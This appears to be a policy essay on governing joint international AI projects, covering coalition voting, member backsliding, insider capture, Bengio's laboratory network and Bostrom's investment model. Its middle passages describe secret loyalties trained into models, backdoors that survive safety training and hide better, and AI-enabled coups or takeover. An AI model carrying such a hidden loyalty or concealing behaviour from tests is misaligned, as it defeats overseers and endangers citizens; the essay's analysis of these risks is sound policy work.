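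Intelsat shows that governments can end a monopoly as well as create one. Its members had agreed to consult before setting up rival satellite systems that might do it significant economic harm. In 1984 President Reagan decided that separate American systems were in the national interest, and in 1988 a private competitor, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite. But Intelsat had no way to resist its strongest member. Hadshar and Davidson's argument is strongest for the kind of project they were worried about, one that has grown powerful enough to ignore whoever is supposed to enforce the rules.

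### What a coalition adds

MacAskill, in his proposal for Forethought, argued that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy. He gave two reasons. First, each country will fear that the others might disempower it, so the members will probably demand checks and balances. Second, few democratic leaders want authoritarian rule, so the median leader of several is much less likely to want it than one leader picked at random. He was comparing a joint project with an American one, and he still counted concentration of power as a disadvantage of a joint project compared with well-regulated private companies.

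Members of earlier joint projects demanded safeguards, as the British did over the Multilateral Force, but getting them was harder. *Forethought series*, an introduction to the research behind MacAskill's proposal, explains that the plan gives other countries influence over only a few decisions and leaves the rest to the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects partners in an American-led project to have even less influence. The United States would consult them and then decide, and their main protection would be the threat to leave. That threat would lose much of its force once the project had built AGI, as Britain lost most of its influence over the American bomb once the bomb existed.

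The safeguards that member governments demand because they fear each other may protect those governments but not their citizens. Citizens benefit only when their government's interests match their own. A German minister who fears that Washington will cut Germany off from AGI has good reason to ask for a veto, but no similar reason to ask for rules that would stop the German government from using AI against its own opposition.

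MacAskill's claim about the median leader is strongest when every leader has an equal say. Suppose the leader of each of the nine founding countries has a 10 percent chance of wanting to use the project to seize lasting power. The last column below also includes a 5 percent chance that one political movement spreads through all nine countries and raises each leader's chance to 60 percent. These numbers are invented.

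| Situation | Chance if the leaders are independent | Chance if one movement may sweep all nine |
|---|---|---|
| The American leader wants to misuse the project | 10% | 12.5% |
| The American leader and at least five others want to | 0.004% | 1.8% |
| At least one of the nine leaders wants to | 61% | 63% |

With 52 percent of the votes, the American leader can decide ordinary matters alone, so on those the coalition gives no more protection than an American project would. Major decisions are much safer if they really do require the other founders' consent. But most of that safety depends on the assumption that the leaders' politics are unrelated. Allowing for a small chance that they share a political movement makes a successful abuse of power by the group about 400 times more likely.

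The bottom row of the table shows a problem for any power that a single member can use alone. The more countries join, the more likely it is that at least one will have a leader who wants to abuse the project. If each member has a usable copy of the model, this risk could outweigh the protection from group voting.

### When a member stops being a democracy

Alliances of democracies have rarely expelled a member for becoming a dictatorship. The treaty that founded NATO in 1949 commits its members to democracy, but Portugal was a dictatorship when it signed. Greek officers seized power in 1967 and ruled until 1974, and Turkish generals took over in 1980. All three countries stayed in the alliance, which valued their territory and bases and had no procedure for expelling a member.

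The European Union has a procedure for suspending a member's votes. All the other members must first agree that the accused government has seriously and persistently broken the union's basic values. By 2018 the union had opened proceedings against Poland and Hungary, and each government promised to block a decision against the other. A joint AI project could avoid this by letting a two-thirds majority suspend a member, with no vote for any government under investigation.

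Suspending New Zealand would probably work, because it would have few of the project's computers. Suspending the United States would be largely symbolic unless the partners could also disable the half of the project's computers located there.

### Governments that want the same thing

Members who fear each other may still agree on how to treat their own citizens. Five of the nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal already share intelligence. In November 2013 The Guardian, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that two of them had made an agreement in 2007 in which Britain let the US National Security Agency keep and analyse data on British people not suspected of wrongdoing. Neither government had a reason to stop the other, because both wanted the data.

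A joint AI project would create more opportunities of this kind. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that governments could use AI surveillance, policing and weapons to strengthen their hold on power. Several governments might want such tools, and each could tell its parliament that the partners had insisted on them.

Membership does make some secrets harder to keep, because more parliaments can ask questions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects a costly allied project to cause public debate in several countries, and contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, which President Roosevelt hid from his vice president and most of Congress. But a debate about a project's budget may not reveal how intelligence agencies use its models, and the British agreement stayed secret for six years. Courts, parliamentary committees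 and journalists would need their own ways to find out, because the members might not want to expose each other.

### Capture from within

Directors, staff or contractors can capture a project even if all its member governments behave well. These insiders usually know more than the people who oversee them. The Acheson-Lilienthal group feared that inspectors who did no research would fall behind the scientists they were watching. Government representatives who meet a few times a year would fall behind on AI in the same way, and depend on the project's staff for most of what they knew.

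Legal authority over a project may also have little effect if its staff refuse to accept it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. The staff may have been right about him, so this was not necessarily capture, but the board could not use its full power to remove him without risking the company.

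The governments in MacAskill's project would face a similar risk, because a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would do the development. Hiring two companies would give the governments a second source of expertise and a replacement if one rebelled, but it would also bring back some of the competition the project was supposed to end.

Managers can also win over their overseers with money. FIFA, which runs world football, answers to more than 200 national associations with one vote each, and its leaders gave them development money. On 27 May 2015 Swiss police arrested seven officials in Zurich on American corruption charges. Two days later the associations re-elected FIFA's president, Sepp Blatter, who had not been charged, by 133 votes to 73. He announced his resignation within the week. The large membership had done little to restrain the managers, and the pressure came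 from prosecutors in the United States, which had only one vote.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI would make capture from within easier. People who seize a state have always needed many others to help them or stand aside, and soldiers and officials can refuse. Leaders who replaced these soldiers and officials with obedient AI would no longer need their consent. A few insiders might also secretly use the best models to plan a takeover or develop weapons before anyone else had access to comparable ones.

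They also described secret loyalties, which are hidden tendencies, deliberately trained into a model, to serve a particular person or group. An insider could add training examples that teach the model to favour that person or group only in certain situations. The model would behave normally in tests. If the project then used it to help train the next model, it could pass the loyalty on, perhaps until armies and ministries were relying on its successors.

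Nobody has demonstrated an AI model that could carry out a coup out of loyalty to a person or group, but researchers have built simpler versions of the mechanism. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and in one case seemed to teach the model to hide it better.

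In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. This suggests that overseers of a joint project would need access to the weights and training data. A government whose experts could only use the finished model would probably do no better than the fourth team.

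Hadshar and Davidson thought that a single project would make secret loyalties harder to detect, because fewer independent people would have the skill to find them. A joint project could partly fix this by giving several governments' experts full access to the weights and training records. But more people could then steal them, just as shared centrifuge work gave Khan the chance to steal designs. Divided keys would not help, because they only control who can run the model, and nine governments could hold the keys to a model that was already loyal to somebody else.

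### A project stronger than its members

In 1946, people worried that the proposed atomic authority would be too weak, since its guards could not have stopped a host country's army. An authority with the world's most capable AI might instead be too powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* speculates that the first project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could quickly automate almost the whole economy, raise an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. The project could then choose whether to give power back to governments.

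Nobody knows whether AI could do this. A weaker version of the argument assumes much less. Member governments control a project mainly through things it needs from them, such as money, chips, electricity and land. A project that earned large profits would no longer need their financial contributions, and its suppliers and hosts might come to need its models more than it needed any one of them. Hadshar and Davidson's idea of limiting a project's right to make money would help by keeping it dependent on a budget that members could refuse to renew. But one or two large contributors could then also threaten to ruin the project.

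*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a treaty that would cap the computing power for training AI, and asks when governments should relax the cap. They could do so once a global AI project is created, but the paper argues that such a project is unlikely. It could become powerful compared with any single signatory, so most states would have little reason to want it. If relaxing the cap also required a particular state to join the project, that state could keep the cap in place by staying out. The paper instead recommends that a new organisation spend up to five years working out when development could safely resume.

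This reluctance is only partly reassuring. If governments avoid projects that might outgrow them, they will tend to create those that the strongest member expects to control. MacAskill's American majority fits this pattern. Governments could also misjudge how fast a project would grow, and realise their mistake only after giving up their own laboratories.

Including China in the project would affect both of MacAskill's reasons for trusting a coalition. The United States and China would fear each other more than allies do, so they would probably demand stronger safeguards. But the argument that few democratic leaders want authoritarian rule would not apply to China's leaders. A worldwide project would also have no outside rival to expose its abuses or shelter its critics. If China stayed out, it would remain an outside check on the project, but the members would again have a rival to race.

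### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio's 2023 proposal would keep several centres of power by funding independent non-profit laboratories in a group of democracies. The laboratories would work only on AI that could defend humanity against rogue AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals. An international organisation would set their safety rules, distribute part of the funding and possibly share computing power among them. The laboratories would exchange results privately and publish little that might help an attacker.

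Bengio wanted the laboratories to be non-profit because investors would push for market dominance and secrecy between companies. He wanted them independent of governments because officials might seek military or political advantages. The main benefit would be that if one democracy collapsed or one laboratory lost control of its AI, the others would have comparable systems. This arrangement resembles strategic balance and has some of the same weaknesses. If a dictator took over a host country, the laboratory would still be on its soil. Governments would also provide most of the money, and if the umbrella organisation distributed it, whoever captured that organisation could influence every laboratory.

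Sharing research among many laboratories would sacrifice some security. If the laboratories exchanged trained models, a secret loyalty in one model could also spread to other laboratories, so it would be safer for each to train its own models and exchange only methods.

Training models separately would slow the laboratories down. If the computing power behind the best models grows tenfold a year, a laboratory with a fifth of the group's computers would be about eight months behind a single project that used them all. In April 2026 Bengio estimated that leading Chinese models were roughly six months behind American ones, so dividing the computers equally among five laboratories could eliminate that lead. Pooling the computers for the largest training runs would avoid most of the delay, but the laboratories would then depend on the same model.

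Bengio's concern about concentrated power has not changed since 2023. In *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, Bengio (2024) asked who would control that power and whether it could threaten democracy. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) listed it as one of three catastrophic risks, along with destruction by weaker actors and loss of control over AI. In slides from 2025, Bengio called for treaties backed by technology for checking compliance. He also presented LawZero, his own project to design safer AI, which is a single project and far from a network.

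After the release of Mythos, he objected that private individuals were "deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else", according to Nolan. He wanted a public agency to oversee these decisions, much as the US Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines, and an agreement that included China. He also warned against spreading power by publishing the weights, because anyone could then strip out the safeguards. These proposals are compatible with the network, but they rely more on regulation and treaties than on laboratories that balance each other.

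### Bostrom's open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a model that would spread power through company ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments anywhere could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing an unsafe product, but it would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom described this as "basically the status quo" and said he had no great confidence in it.

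He relies on shares mainly because property rights are old and well tested, unlike a new international body. If rich and powerful people in many countries owned part of the company, they would also have a personal reason to oppose a government that tried to take it.

Bostrom compared the inequality of global share ownership with that of an American government project, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimated a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and everyone else had none, the coefficient for the world would be slightly higher, at about 0.96. Both figures are very high, and distributing profits widely does not necessarily distribute control.

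Bostrom's example of a company has three kinds of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. The numbers are only illustrative, and he wanted votes to be widely distributed if possible. But if one share in every thousand had 1,000 votes and the rest had one each, whoever held that thousandth of the company would have just over half the votes. Since Bostrom suggested that founders might get the strongest shares, this could make it easier for insiders to take control.

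A later government in the host country could also reverse the promise not to seize the company. Egypt seized the Suez Canal Company even though powerful governments backed its foreign shareholders. Bostrom proposes ways to deter seizure, such as putting data centres in several countries, whose governments could take them over if the United States broke its word. This would make the computers somewhat less secure, because more governments would have physical access to them.

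Open global investment would probably slow development very little, since the companies already exist. Deliberately slowing the companies down would be harder, because shareholders expect profits and, if there are several companies, a rival might sell whatever one of them withholds. Bostrom did not choose between one company and several. With one company, governments would hinder its competitors and allow it to buy them, and most of Hadshar and Davidson's objections to a merged project would apply.

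### Regulated private competition

Governments could instead leave development to competing companies and stop any of them from getting too far ahead. Hadshar and Davidson suggested requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. Governments could also make it sell its rivals the weights of any model that took a tenth or less of the effective computing used for its best one. (Effective computing counts better algorithms as extra computing.) If the leader's effective computing grew tenfold a year, this would keep its rivals no more than about a year behind. *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that governments should buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI could not affect all of those systems.

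Competing AI companies might not need much help to survive. Hadshar and Davidson pointed out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two developers can split the revenue equally and both make a profit. So rising training costs could reduce the number of developers without leaving only one.

Forcing AI companies to sell their model weights would make the weights easier to steal. It would also leave the leading company less free to slow down, since its rivals would start from a model nearly as good as its own. A common limit on the speed of development could prevent a race, but it would need a regulator with the power to stop every company. A president who controlled that regulator could favour loyal companies and refuse permission to the others.

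*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* rates private development as less prone to misuse than a national project but more prone than an allied one. Barnett and Scher rated private development as more prone to misuse than a national project. They mostly considered how many groups would obtain dangerous AI, while the first paper focused more on what the developer itself might do with it. A government that fears terrorists more than misuse by its own successors will therefore consider private competition riskier than a national project.
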